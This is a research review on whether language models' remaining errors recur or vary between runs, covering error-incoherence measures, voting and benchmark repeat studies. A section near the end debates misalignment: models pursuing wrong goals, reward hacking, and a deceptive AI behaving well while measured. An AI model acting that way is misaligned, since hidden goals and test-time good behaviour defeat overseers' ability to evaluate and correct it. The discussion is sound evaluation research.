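Averaging independent answers must have this effect when error is measured by squared distance, so the experiment mainly confirms that separate runs behave as independent draws. In the cross-entropy version, bias also decreased slightly with larger groups, which the researchers attribute to the tiny constant they add to every probability. They also note that averaging is often impractical when a model acts in the world, because an agent that has deleted a file or sent a payment usually cannot undo the action and make 31 more attempts.

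### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared model sizes within each group. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Bias fell with size at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell quickly on easy questions and much more slowly on hard ones. As a result, variance's share of the error fell on the easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest. Overall, reasoning length predicted this share better than model size did.

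They repeated the comparison with two other openly available families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, which are not reasoning models and had to be prompted to reason step by step. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence rose with model size for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3.

Errors in the easy groups most closely resemble residual errors because accuracy is highest there. In these groups, larger models made fewer errors, but bias accounted for a greater share of them, which is consistent with either sharpening or a few incorrect answer keys.

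RobertM objects to the emphasis on the hard questions. The abstract highlights that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", but he points out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups and rose only slightly in the fifth. The rises for Qwen3 look like noise to him. He first made a broader claim about the experiments, but narrowed it after a commenter, David Johnston, showed that it did not fit the comparisons between commercial models.

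Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments. He wrote that more intelligent systems clearly had more incoherent errors in two of the three settings in the paper's summary figure, and that only the language-model benchmarks had mixed results. The two settings he relies on are a survey and an experiment with artificial optimizers, and neither measures whether a system repeats an error when it gets the same question again.

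The survey, which Sohl-Dickstein first published in 2023, had 15 participants. Four listed 60 entries, made up of machine learning models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and institutions. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence, which the instructions described partly as how well an entity's behaviour fits the pursuit of a single fixed goal. Entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. However, the coherence rankings are opinions about goals, and a company that pursues many goals could still do each of its tasks very consistently.

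### The artificial optimizers

In the optimizer experiment, where Hägele and colleagues found that bias fell much faster with model size than variance did, small models had to find the lowest point of the function

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where x is a point with four coordinates, b is the location of the minimum, and A is a matrix that makes the surface a long, narrow valley. (Its condition number, the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature, was 50.) A conventional program walked downhill from 20,000 random starting points, taking 4,096 steps of fixed length each time. The researchers wrote out every position and step as a string of digits and trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the next step from the current position. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters.

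Each trained model then started from 4,096 new points and took 2,048 steps by itself, with each predicted step determining its next position. The larger models stayed close to the correct path for longer, and their error-incoherence was higher. Error-incoherence also rose over the course of the steps for models of every size. It levelled off sooner for the smaller models because they got stuck and stopped adding variance.

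Here, "variance" instead refers to differences between the end points of walks with different starting points. The models ran at temperature zero, so a model that starts twice from the same point follows the same path and makes the same error. If systematic errors are those that recur when the same question is rerun, every error in this experiment is systematic.

The two meanings can differ widely. Suppose a model always stops one unit short of the minimum. If the starting points surround the minimum evenly, the end points form a ring around it, and their average is the minimum. The calculation then gives zero bias and counts all of the error as variance, even though the model makes the same mistake every time.

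The experiment therefore can't show that training removes repeatable mistakes before random ones, though it may still reveal something about the order in which models learn a task. Johnston, in his comments on RobertM's post, reads it as evidence that models learn the right target before they become reliable at reaching it. RobertM answers that the small models missed the minimum because they lacked the ability, and that this has no bearing on whether a capable system would have the wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein puts more trust in such toy systems, because patterns in how loss falls with model size have often held from very small models to large ones.

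Without the survey and the optimizers, the only evidence about model size is the mixed benchmark results. RobertM seems right that these do not support the claim that error-incoherence generally rises with size. Sohl-Dickstein's more careful claim, that greater intelligence does not consistently lower error-incoherence on a fixed task, fits the published plots.

### A bias in the measure itself

Graham and colleagues raise a more technical objection about using the cross-entropy version of error-incoherence when models answer with a single letter. The comparisons of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 all used that format.

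Let p_g be the share of runs that give the correct answer to a question, and p_m the share that give the model's most common answer. A run that picks one letter assigns the constant 10⁻¹² to every other option. A correct run therefore has an error of almost zero, and a wrong run has an error of L = −log(10⁻¹²) ≈ 27.6. The average error is (1 − p_g)L.

Because the average answer in this version is a geometric mean, every run that does not pick an option lowers that option's weight enormously. Nearly all the weight therefore ends up on the most common answer, even if its lead is small. This gives the approximations

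squared bias ≈ (p_m − p_g)L

variance ≈ (1 − p_m)L

If the most common answer is correct, p_m equals p_g and the bias is zero. Error-incoherence on that question is then close to 1, no matter how rarely the model errs.

To show the effect, Graham and colleagues made up four sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the code Hägele and colleagues released. The table compares these scores with the values the other two versions give for the same answers.

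| Correct answers | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Right-or-wrong | Brier | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The versions nearly agree on the first and last rows but differ widely on the middle two. A value near 1 for the second row is defensible if the question is whether averaging would help, because a vote over very many runs would pick the correct answer. But it does not mean that nearly every failed attempt would succeed on a second try, since only four in nine would.

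For a whole test, the approximations give

error-incoherence ≈ Σ (1 − p_m) / Σ (1 − p_g)

The numerator is how often the model departs from its own most common answer, and the denominator is how often it is wrong. Questions that a model gets wrong in every run add only to the denominator. When a better model solves them, the ratio can rise even though that model changes its answers less often than the weaker one.

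A weak model might get 50 of 100 questions wrong every time and answer the other 50 correctly in 80% of runs. In an average run, it departs from its usual answer on 10 questions and is wrong on 60, so its error-incoherence is 10/60, or 0.17. A stronger model might get only 10 questions wrong every time and answer the other 90 correctly in 92% of runs. It departs from its usual answer on 7.2 questions and is wrong on 17.2, so its error-incoherence is 7.2/17.2, or 0.42. The stronger model is more consistent and more accurate, but its error-incoherence is more than twice as high.

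Graham and colleagues then went back to the original data for the three openly available families and computed four other measures:

- the entropy of the answers, which is zero if all runs agree and grows as they spread out
- how often two runs of the same question disagree
- how often a run departs from the most common answer
- how often a model gets wrong a question that it usually gets right.

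On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family. However, error-incoherence was higher for the largest model in Qwen3 and Gemma 3. On GPQA, the four measures also fell from the smallest model to the largest, both on the full test and on its hardest fifth.

These findings do not contradict the original plots, because amounts and shares measure different things. A larger model gives inconsistent answers to hard questions less often, but departures from its usual answer can still make up a larger share of its remaining errors. The amounts show how often a system will give inconsistent answers. For residual errors the share matters too, but a rise in the cross-entropy share partly reflects higher accuracy.

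The results on reasoning length are more convincing. Accuracy falls on questions with longer reasoning, which enlarges the denominator and should lower the ratio, yet the ratio rises. Long and short attempts are about equally accurate, so their denominators are about equal too. The higher ratio for longer attempts must then come from a larger numerator, which means that the models departed from their usual answers more often. This argument applies directly to Qwen3, which answered with letters. It is only suggestive for the commercial models, because their main results used probabilities.

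### Tests on models from 2026

No one seems to have published a full repeat of the experiments on reasoning models from 2026. The closest work is another part of the study by Graham and colleagues, who put 175 short questions to 16 commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They chose questions with a clear-cut or high-stakes answer, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers, so that ambiguity or indifference could not easily explain inconsistent answers. Each model answered each question 20 times, and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers into groups that contradict each other.

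The commercial models rarely contradicted themselves. All 20 answers to a question were compatible for 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. The average entropy was 0.06; it would be 0 if every answer took the same position and 0.69 if two positions were equally common. The researchers also asked 20 factual questions in three framings, for example with an offer of a tip or with a threat. For at least 17 of these questions, every commercial model kept to one position across all 60 answers to a question.

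This experiment does not test the finding about reasoning length, because Graham and colleagues switched reasoning off for most of the models that have it, set it to low for the rest, and did not intend the questions to be difficult. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times would also count as perfectly consistent. The experiment does show that recent models vary little on clear questions, so large variance in a questionnaire may come partly from the questions.

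Graham and colleagues also tested versions of GPT-4.1 that they or others had fine-tuned (trained further) on narrow and mostly harmful material. These versions contradicted themselves much more. One trained to write insecure code had an average entropy of 0.89, and its score in school mathematics fell from 94% to 78%. Another, trained on answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, was also clearly less consistent than the original model but scored about the same in mathematics, at 95%. Further training can therefore make a model's answers less stable in one area without lowering its accuracy in another. In two versions trained on politically slanted answers about economics, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored normal consistency, although the researchers ran only a few such trials.

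### From error types to misalignment

Hägele and colleagues also suggest that the failures of much more capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. If so, they argue, researchers should worry relatively more about badly chosen training goals and about reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its training measures success.

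They offer two general reasons for expecting inconsistent failures. The first is that small deviations accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. The second is that a language model is not an optimizer by nature, so developers have to train it to become one. Systems that optimize a fixed goal have "measure zero" among all systems that change over time, which roughly means that a random choice would never produce one. RobertM replies that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, which training produces without trouble. Sohl-Dickstein agrees, and says his point is that each such property takes work. The measure-zero argument therefore doesn't help determine which property training establishes first.

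After the criticism, the researchers revised the abstract and the blog post. They had written in the abstract that the longer models reason and act, "the more incoherent they become", and they now say this only of the models' failures. In the blog post, they had presented the results as evidence about future AI failures, and they now call them "a piece of evidence". One of the researchers conceded on LessWrong that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligent systems. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, which he said they had put together much more hastily than the paper, but he continued to defend the paper.

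David Johnston made the most careful argument for a link between the measurements and misalignment. He argued that if AI systems become very good at achieving goals in general before training has given them the right goal, they should pursue the wrong goal competently and fail in consistent ways. Scattered failures in capable models would be evidence against this scenario, and he described the paper's results as extremely weak evidence of this kind. RobertM expects both bias and variance to fall as models improve, and thinks either could fall faster in a world with deceptive AI.

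The two sides also disagree about the hypothetical model with a tiny variance and a far tinier bias. RobertM does not find its high error-incoherence reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein would much prefer such a model, because any unwanted goal it pursued would differ between copies and would not last. The definition of error-incoherence implies that the goals would differ between copies, but not that they would be short-lived. Error-incoherence is measured by comparing the outcomes of separate runs, so a system could adopt a different goal in each run and pursue it steadily until the run ends. Johnston considers this possibility but thinks it is unstable, because a system that picks its goal so loosely would probably pick a different one later.

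Another commenter notes that acting at random is sometimes the best strategy, as in games like poker where a predictable player loses. A perfect player's moves would vary from run to run, and a measure of variance might count this as noise. This is not a problem on tests with one correct answer per question, but it would be in negotiation or creative work.

The choice of tasks is a more serious limitation. Hägele and colleagues believe that none of their tasks involved a meaningful mismatch between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted. If so, most of the bias they measured probably reflects missing knowledge or skill, and a wrong goal had little opportunity to appear. Sohl-Dickstein is right that scheming during the test would show up as bias, but RobertM answers that a deceptive system would behave well while anyone was measuring it. To learn how wrong goals affect the mix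 of bias and variance, researchers would need to repeat the measurements on models deliberately rewarded for the wrong thing in training, using tasks where that goal and the intended one lead to different answers.

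## Whether the same questions fail again

Asking a model the same question again and counting how often it fails a second time is a simpler test than splitting error into bias and variance. Several groups published such counts in 2026, though mostly for models with well under 95% accuracy. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to studying residual errors, because it looked for rare failures on problems that models nearly always solve. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000.

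### Rare failures in school mathematics

Kim and colleagues built nine templates from GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Each template keeps the structure of a problem but changes its names and numbers, which gives about 100,000 versions. One template's problem is to calculate how much fruit a farmer can harvest in a year, given the size of the field, the number of fruits per hectare and the months between harvests.

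They tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They generated between 16 and 40 answers to each question, depending on the model, and simulated majority votes by drawing 4 to 24 answers from them. They counted a question as a failure if the vote was wrong or tied.

Rare failures are expensive to measure. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, a researcher who picks questions evenly needs about ten million of them to get a standard error of one tenth of the rate. Kim and colleagues reduced this cost with the cross-entropy method. It starts by sampling evenly, checks which names and numbers appear in the failures, makes those values more likely in the next batch, and repeats this for ten rounds. The failure rate is then estimated as

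estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ f(Z) × P(Z)/Q(Z)

where N is the number of sampled questions, f(Z) is 1 if the vote on question Z fails and 0 otherwise, P(Z) is the question's probability under even sampling, and Q(Z) is its probability under the new sampling. A failure on a question that comes up ten times too often therefore counts as a tenth of a failure.

This method saves work only if failures cluster. On the harvest template, it cut the number of questions needed for Gemini by a factor of up to 156. On a template about popcorn, where Gemini failed more often and its failures were spread out, it barely reduced the number.

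With 16 votes, the failure rates on a template about fish attached to a larger animal were 0.025% for gpt-oss, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. Nine of the 27 combinations of model and template produced no failures, so Kim and colleagues left them out of the analysis. Four of the other 18 had failure rates above 1% even with the most votes, and the highest was 7.2%, although Kim and colleagues describe all the error rates as well below 1%.

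Many of the failures involved a single value:

- On a template about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures came when the ratio had 1 as the number of cups of water. With 15 possible values, an even spread would put about 7% there. Qwen tended to convert cups into teaspoons, which the problem does not call for.
- On a template about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss's failures involved the fraction 2/7, one of 31 possible fractions. In one example, it calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.
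- On the harvest template, 81% of Gemini's failures came when the field measured 35 units, one of nine possible sizes. Gemini had trouble multiplying 35 by 43.

The harvest template also shows that a model's failures can cluster on one kind of question even when it often answers that kind correctly. Kim and colleagues measured clustering by total variation distance, the share of failures that would have to move to make the distribution even. With 16 votes, the most used, Gemini's distances for the field size and the number of fruits were the largest possible, so practically all of its remaining failures involved 35 × 43. This pair appears in one question in 540, or about 0.19% of the template. Gemini failed on only 0.095% of questions, so the vote must have been right on about half of those with this pair.

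The wrong answers can also vary. In one printed example, Qwen has to work out what percentage 319 is of 1,276. The correct answer is exactly 25. Three of the first seven answers are correct, and the other four are 24.75, 24.7, 24.73 and 24.72. The model often fails this question, but a vote over these seven answers would be right because 25 is the most common.

Kim and colleagues conclude that failures are "systematic, not random". This is well supported for failures that remain after voting, but voting removes many random errors before failures are counted. On the harvest template, Gemini's failure rate fell by about nine-tenths, from 0.87% with four votes to 0.095% with 16, partly because ties are more common with four votes. Kim and colleagues report no failure rates for single answers, and they expect failures to be less concentrated without voting. We therefore can't infer from their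 results what share of a model's errors in single answers would recur.

### The same input again

In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed six models each of 300 pictures three times, without combining the answers by vote. Each picture had a spiral line with eight coloured dots on it, and the models were asked for the colours in order along the line. People got at least 98.6% of the pictures right whether the spiral was loose or tight. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 94.7% on loose spirals to 20.3% on tight ones, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 96.0% to 48.3%. Across all the pictures, average accuracy ranged from about 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 78% for Gemini 3 Flash.

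To measure agreement between runs, Hong and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here, two runs agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. Kappa is more informative than plain agreement because two unrelated runs with 95% accuracy would agree on about 90% of pictures by chance. If both runs have the same accuracy μ, kappa equals the correlation ρ between their results, so a rerun would fix a share μ(1 − κ) of the failures.

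Kappa ranged from 0.64 for Kimi K3 to 0.96 for GLM-4.6V. It was 0.78 for GPT-5.4 and 0.65 for Gemini 3 Flash, so a rerun would fix about 14% of GPT-5.4's failures and 27% of Gemini's.

Mixing easy and hard pictures raises kappa, because all runs tend to succeed on the loose spirals and fail on the tight ones. If tightness were the only thing that made pictures differ in difficulty, the published accuracies would give a kappa of about 0.40 for GPT-5.4 and 0.27 for Gemini 3 Flash. The measured values are much higher, so the models must also have failed repeatedly on certain pictures among those of equal tightness.

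When two runs both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence between 42% and 74% of the time, depending on the model. Eight colours can be put in 40,320 orders, so random guesses would almost never match. However, the models often jumped from the correct turn of the spiral to the next one out, so there were far fewer likely wrong answers.

The figures imply that after GPT-5.4 fails on a picture, a second attempt is right about 14% of the time, repeats the same wrong sequence about 40% of the time, and gives a different wrong sequence about 46% of the time. So a model can fail repeatedly on the same picture but give different wrong answers.

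The loose spirals are closest to the high-accuracy case. Gemini 3 Flash made about four errors per 100 of these pictures, and in every error it named the wrong first dot. Hong and colleagues don't report how often errors repeated at each level of tightness, so it is unclear whether the model failed on the same loose spirals each time.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested 12 newer AI agents on data analysis. Each task combines a dataset with an invented story, such as one about whether irrigation increases soil erosion. On some tasks, the data cannot settle the question, and the correct response is to decline to answer. Each agent attempted every task three times. The table covers the 97 tasks on the harder exam that have a right-or-wrong answer, and its counts are calculated from the published percentages.

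| Model | Passed all three runs | Mixed results | Failed all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 84 | 8 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 79 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62 | 26 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 42 | 24 |

Models differ greatly in how consistently they fail the same tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each failed nine tasks in all three runs, but GPT-5.5 failed another 26 in only some of the runs, compared with nine for Fable.

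GPT-6 Astra passed 90.4% of its 291 attempts and failed 28. The five tasks it failed on all three attempts account for 15 of these failures. The other 13 are spread over eight tasks, so it must have failed five of those twice and three once. These counts imply that if it failed a task in one run, it had about a 71% chance of failing the same task in another.

On the easier exam, Astra passed 96.1% of its attempts at 34 right-or-wrong tasks. Its four failures were on two tasks, each of which it failed twice and passed once. This is the most relevant result for a leading model above 95% accuracy, but four failures are too few to say much about Astra's residual errors in general.

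Leban and colleagues also found that crashes and other tool problems rarely recurred when an agent started again, while mistakes in the data analysis itself recurred most. The most common reasoning error was claiming that the available information could determine an effect when it could not.

They then gave three agents ten attempts at each of 45 tasks. On the tasks graded right or wrong, Astra's chance of passing at least one attempt was close to its chance of passing every attempt, so its results hardly changed from one attempt to the next. For GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B, the gap between these two chances widened greatly with more attempts, so many of their failures were on tasks they passed at other times.

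### The same theorem in different words

An error that recurs with one wording of a question may disappear with another. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) asked nine models whether mathematical statements were true. They had GPT-4o reword each of 50 true theorems in several ways, for instance by turning √x ≥ 0 into 0 ≤ √x. Accuracy over all 366 statements ranged from 86.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 96.4% for DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini.

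For each model, Thomas and Thomas selected the theorems it judged correctly as originally worded, then checked whether any rewording flipped its answer to a wrong one. To test whether these flips were reproducible, they ran each statement eight times at a temperature of 0.7. They called a flip systematic if at most two of the eight answers were correct, and stochastic if three, four or five were.

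For Claude Haiku 4.5, 18 theorems (37.5%) had a flip of either kind and 17 (35.4%) had a systematic one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 6 (12.8%) and 5 (10.6%). Each model therefore had only one theorem whose flips were purely stochastic. Thomas and Thomas left the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 out of this comparison because their sampling temperature cannot be adjusted.

The thresholds make this result look stronger than it is. A statement that a model gets right in six or seven of eight runs doesn't count as a flip. System B, which fails every question 5% of the time, would fail three or more of eight runs on only about 0.6% of statements, so this method would miss nearly all of its errors. A theorem also counts as systematic if one of its rewordings fails consistently, even if the model errs at random on others. The experiment shows that when a rewording causes frequent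 failures, it usually causes them in most runs, but it provides little evidence about occasional errors.

Thomas and Thomas also tested whether failures cluster on particular theorems. They shuffled each model's right and wrong results among all the statements 10,000 times and measured the share of theorems the model got right in every wording. This share was on average about nine percentage points higher in the real data than in the shuffled data, and the difference was statistically significant for six of the eight models in this test. The failures therefore affected fewer theorems than they would have if they were spread at random.

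Some repeated failures might come from faulty rewordings. People checked one group of 15 rewordings and found that seven had changed the meaning of the theorem. Thomas and Thomas excluded rewordings that most of the models failed, but this filter could miss a faulty rewording that only a few models failed.

The errors also tended towards rejection, more strongly than we would expect if they were random. In a separate test with subtly false versions of the theorems, rewording led Haiku to reject a true theorem it had accepted in 39.6% of cases. In 14.6% of cases, it led Haiku to accept a false statement it had correctly rejected.

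### The same question with new documents

Each question in MortarBench, the test about mortgage applications, comes with two different sets of documents, so more than the wording changes. Toles and colleagues compared failures between the two sets using a risk ratio, which is the chance that a model fails a question with one set if it failed with the other, divided by the chance that it fails if it succeeded with the other. The table shows both chances for four of the seven models.

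| Model | Error rate | Fails again after a failure | Fails after a success | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.9% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.2% | 67.2% | 9.9% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.0% | 61.3% | 10.9% | 5.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 67.7% | 86.4% | 28.6% | 3.0 |

None of these models is near 95% accuracy. Mistral has the lowest risk ratio even though its failures recur most often. It fails so many questions that it has a 28.6% chance of failing even after a success, and since its chance of failing after a failure can't exceed 100%, its ratio could not have been higher than about 3.5. The risk ratio can therefore rise as a model becomes more accurate, even if its failures recur less often.

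A high risk ratio also doesn't mean that each failure will probably recur. If a model's attempts at a question are independent, its chance of failing again after a failure is 1 minus the right-or-wrong error-incoherence. With q as its chance of failing a given question,

chance of failing after a success = Σ q(1 − q) / Σ (1 − q)

A model would average 95% on a 100-question test if it failed ten questions half the time, at random, and never failed the other 90. After failing a question, it would have a 50% chance of failing it again, because the question must be one of the ten. After answering a question correctly, it would have only about a 2.6% chance of failing it next time, because most correct answers come from the other 90. The risk ratio would be 19, higher than for any model on MortarBench, even though the failures on each of the ten questions are random.

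A risk ratio above 1 shows that failures cluster on certain questions, but not how often a failure recurs. Across the seven models, a question that failed once had a 61% to 86% chance of failing again. These figures may understate how often errors would recur with identical inputs, because some second sets of documents may have been easier for the model than the first.

The errors on MortarBench also have a consistent direction. On questions that ask for a list of transactions, Gemini wrongly included transactions on about 37 questions per trial but never left out a correct one. Toles and colleagues then asked the models to rate how certain they were of each transaction and kept only the most certain ones. For Gemini, this cut the number of questions with wrong additions to about 29, but correct transactions were now missing on about three.

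They also read 36 of Gemini's wrong answers to such questions. A third came from misclassifying a transaction, for example by treating a personal loan as an instalment purchase. Another 22% came from gaps in knowledge, as when Gemini treated all wire transfers as international. They suggest that more specific prompts might prevent other errors, because the models misinterpret certain questions that have a specific meaning in the mortgage industry. Some of the repeated failures may therefore come from industry conventions that the prompts didn't explain.

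### Repeated failures and long reasoning

In all three tests of repeated failure without voting (the spirals, CausalDS and MortarBench), most of the leading models' failures recurred, except for Astra's four failures on the easier exam. This seems to conflict with Hägele and colleagues' finding that variance makes up a growing share of error as models reason for longer, but differences in method explain part of the discrepancy.

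The failures in the school mathematics study look so systematic because voting over 16 answers removes most random errors. The failures that remain would be mostly systematic even if most of a model's single-answer errors were random.

How systematic the errors look also depends on how variance is defined. For one-letter answers, the cross-entropy version of error-incoherence is close to 1 on any question where the model's most common answer is correct, even if 40% of its failures would recur. Counting repeated failures would make the same answers look more systematic.

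All-or-nothing scoring has a similar effect on tasks with long answers. On the spirals and MortarBench's lists, two attempts with different mistakes both count as failures. More than half of GPT-5.4's repeated failures on the spirals were different wrong sequences, and a measure that compares the answers themselves would count some of this as variance.

The tasks also required less reasoning. Hong and colleagues allowed no explanations, Toles and colleagues told the models not to think out loud, and Thomas and Thomas limited the models without built-in reasoning to 20 tokens. If models become less consistent as they reason for longer, errors in short answers like these should be more repeatable.

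This explanation fits CausalDS less well. Leban and colleagues used high reasoning effort where they could and let the agents write and run code, yet Astra's failures on the harder exam still mostly recurred. Across the agents, the number of tokens used had no clear link to the share of inconsistent failures. GPT-5.5 used about 64,000 tokens per task and had more mixed results than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used about 440,000. But these totals count earlier text again each time an agent sends it back to the model, and the models differ in many other ways. A proper test would compare long and short attempts by one agent at the same task, as Hägele and colleagues did.

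## Whether more computation removes the remaining errors

A developer can spend extra computation on more answers to the same question or on longer reasoning before each answer. In both cases, accuracy usually stops rising eventually. With majority voting, the remaining errors are partly systematic, because a vote over many samples returns the model's most common answer whether or not it is correct. But accuracy can level off for several other reasons, so a plateau alone does not show that the remaining errors are systematic, and few researchers have checked whether they are.

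### Where voting levels off

*From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed check. It tested how well two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, plan analyses for disaster response. Each task calls for a workflow that combines some of 26 specialised tools, such as one for assessing damage to buildings, and passes results from one tool to the next. A workflow counted as correct only if it exactly matched an expert-validated reference. The researchers collected 32 workflows per task from GPT-4o-mini and 34 from Qwen, then selected the most frequent one.

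In one run of Qwen on 183 tasks, a single sample was correct on 107. A vote among four or more samples was correct on 124 to 129 tasks, and adding samples beyond four made little difference. But the number of tasks with at least one correct workflow among the samples kept rising, to 159. Of the 54 tasks the vote still got wrong at the end, 30 had a correct workflow among the samples that lost the vote, and 24 had none.

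More than half of the remaining errors were therefore on tasks that the model sometimes solved. But the voted answers were very repeatable. When the researchers ran the whole procedure again, the same wrong workflow won on 24 of the 25 tasks where a correct one was outvoted in both runs. As in the example of 1,000 questions, voting made a mixed set of errors look systematic.

Most of the errors were also real mistakes. Three people reviewed 60 cases in which a correct workflow had been outvoted, and agreed that 57 of the winning workflows contained a wrong tool or a wrong connection between steps. The other three were correct plans with independent steps in a different order. The reviewers could see labels that a language model had already assigned, so their judgments weren't fully independent.

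Some of these repeatable errors depended on the prompt. Chen and colleagues also sampled GPT-4o-mini with a different prompt, and a wrong workflow outvoted a correct one on 22 tasks. The original prompt led to the same wrong winner on only five of these. On one task, a wrong workflow that won 25 of 32 votes under the original prompt got only one or two under the other. Of the 15 tasks Qwen lost under both prompts, 14 had the same wrong winner, but counting only tasks lost under both makes agreement more likely.

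Accuracy with voting was only about 70% in these experiments. A system with 98% accuracy could have a different mix of errors.

### Voting on whether a solution is valid

The gains from voting can also level off when a model checks others' work. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss-120b up to 64 times whether a mathematical proof was valid. They rejected the proof if the share of negative verdicts reached a threshold chosen to reject at most 5% of valid proofs.

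On 58 invalid and 50 valid solutions to Putnam competition problems, increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 changed the share of invalid solutions caught from 41.4% to 39.7%, a difference of one solution. On a set of research-level problems, the share stayed at 35.6%.

At this plateau, the model may still have rejected a missed invalid solution in most runs. The threshold would have let the solution pass if the model rejected some valid ones just as often. The thresholds that Nie and colleagues calculated from a separate set of 100 valid Putnam solutions suggest that this happened, since they imply that the model rejected at least two of those solutions in all 16 runs and at least six in 14 or more. Extra votes give a more precise estimate of how often the model rejects each solution, but they don't change that rate.

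The same model did much better when the researchers used the computation differently. In their method, OSVerify, the model first lists specific suspected errors in the whole solution and in parts of it, then judges repeatedly whether each one is real and serious. Using about 128,000 tokens per solution, OSVerify caught 86.2% of the invalid Putnam solutions, compared with 41.4% for voting.

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose the best settings on the same solutions they used for testing. With thresholds from the separate set, OSVerify still caught 45 of the 58 invalid solutions, while voting caught none. Under a looser limit of 10%, OSVerify caught 47 and voting caught 17. The model could evidently detect many errors that it missed when judging a whole solution at once, so more votes on the same question stopped helping well before the model reached the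 limit of its ability.

### A large loss from voting

*Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) reports a case in which accuracy fell sharply with voting. Three openly available models checked worked solutions to linear equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. Some solutions used valid but unusual steps, such as doubling both sides before collecting terms. The models had to judge whether the final answer was right and whether every step was valid, and to name the first wrong step, if any.

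On solutions with unusual steps, GPT-OSS 20B judged the final answer correctly in 76.3% of cases when it answered once without random sampling, but in only 32.0% when it took a majority vote over seven random samples. Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that voting can make an incorrect judgment more stable. The models they tested tended to treat unfamiliar steps as mistakes, an error that voting would preserve.

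However, voting alone cannot explain a fall this large. If the seven samples are independent and their majority is correct on 32% of questions, a single sample can be correct on at most about 46%. Single-sample accuracy reaches this limit when the model always gets about 23% of the questions right and gets each of the others right in 29% of samples. The majority is then correct on only 12% of those other questions.

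At least 30 points of the fall must therefore have another cause. The change to random sampling is one candidate, although the temperature was only 0.3, which usually has a modest effect. The voted answers also look inconsistent, because they marked 96% of the valid solutions with unusual steps as having no wrong step but only 19% as valid. The models may have answered differently under random sampling, or the software may have read their answers differently.

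The results on ordinary solutions are closer to the residual-error case. GPT-OSS made 19 errors in 1,080 judgments of whether every step was valid, and voting cut this to seven. But its accuracy in judging the final answer fell from 97.7% to 85.8%. Nearly all of that loss came from solutions that contained a wrong step but ended in the right answer. The wrong step seems to have influenced the model's judgment of the answer, and in many cases the same mistake appeared in most of the seven samples. Here too, the fall is larger than voting alone could produce.

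### Repeating a question or reordering its options

Repeated sampling with one fixed prompt cannot remove an error that the prompt causes. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separated variation between repeated runs from variation caused by the order of the answer options. The study covered Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities directly to the options it receives, along with twelve imitations of it and six language models. Each model answered 1,700 difficult multiple-choice questions eight times with the options in their original order, and also answered them with the options in the original order, the reverse order and six random orders.

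The two versions of Jev gave the same wrong answer all eight times on 37.5% to 39.3% of questions when the options stayed in the same order, but on only 21.2% to 22.4% when the order changed. So at least two in five of the errors that seemed completely systematic under repetition depended on the order of the options.

Removing this dependence barely helped. Voting over the eight orders was about one percentage point more accurate than a single answer, and Song and colleagues found no clear difference in final accuracy between voting over orders and voting over repetitions. One reason is that Jev often moved from one wrong option to another, and a vote cannot be correct if none of the answers is. When the researchers reversed the order, Jev 1.14 lost 113 correct answers and gained 120, but on another 176 questions it switched from one wrong option to another.

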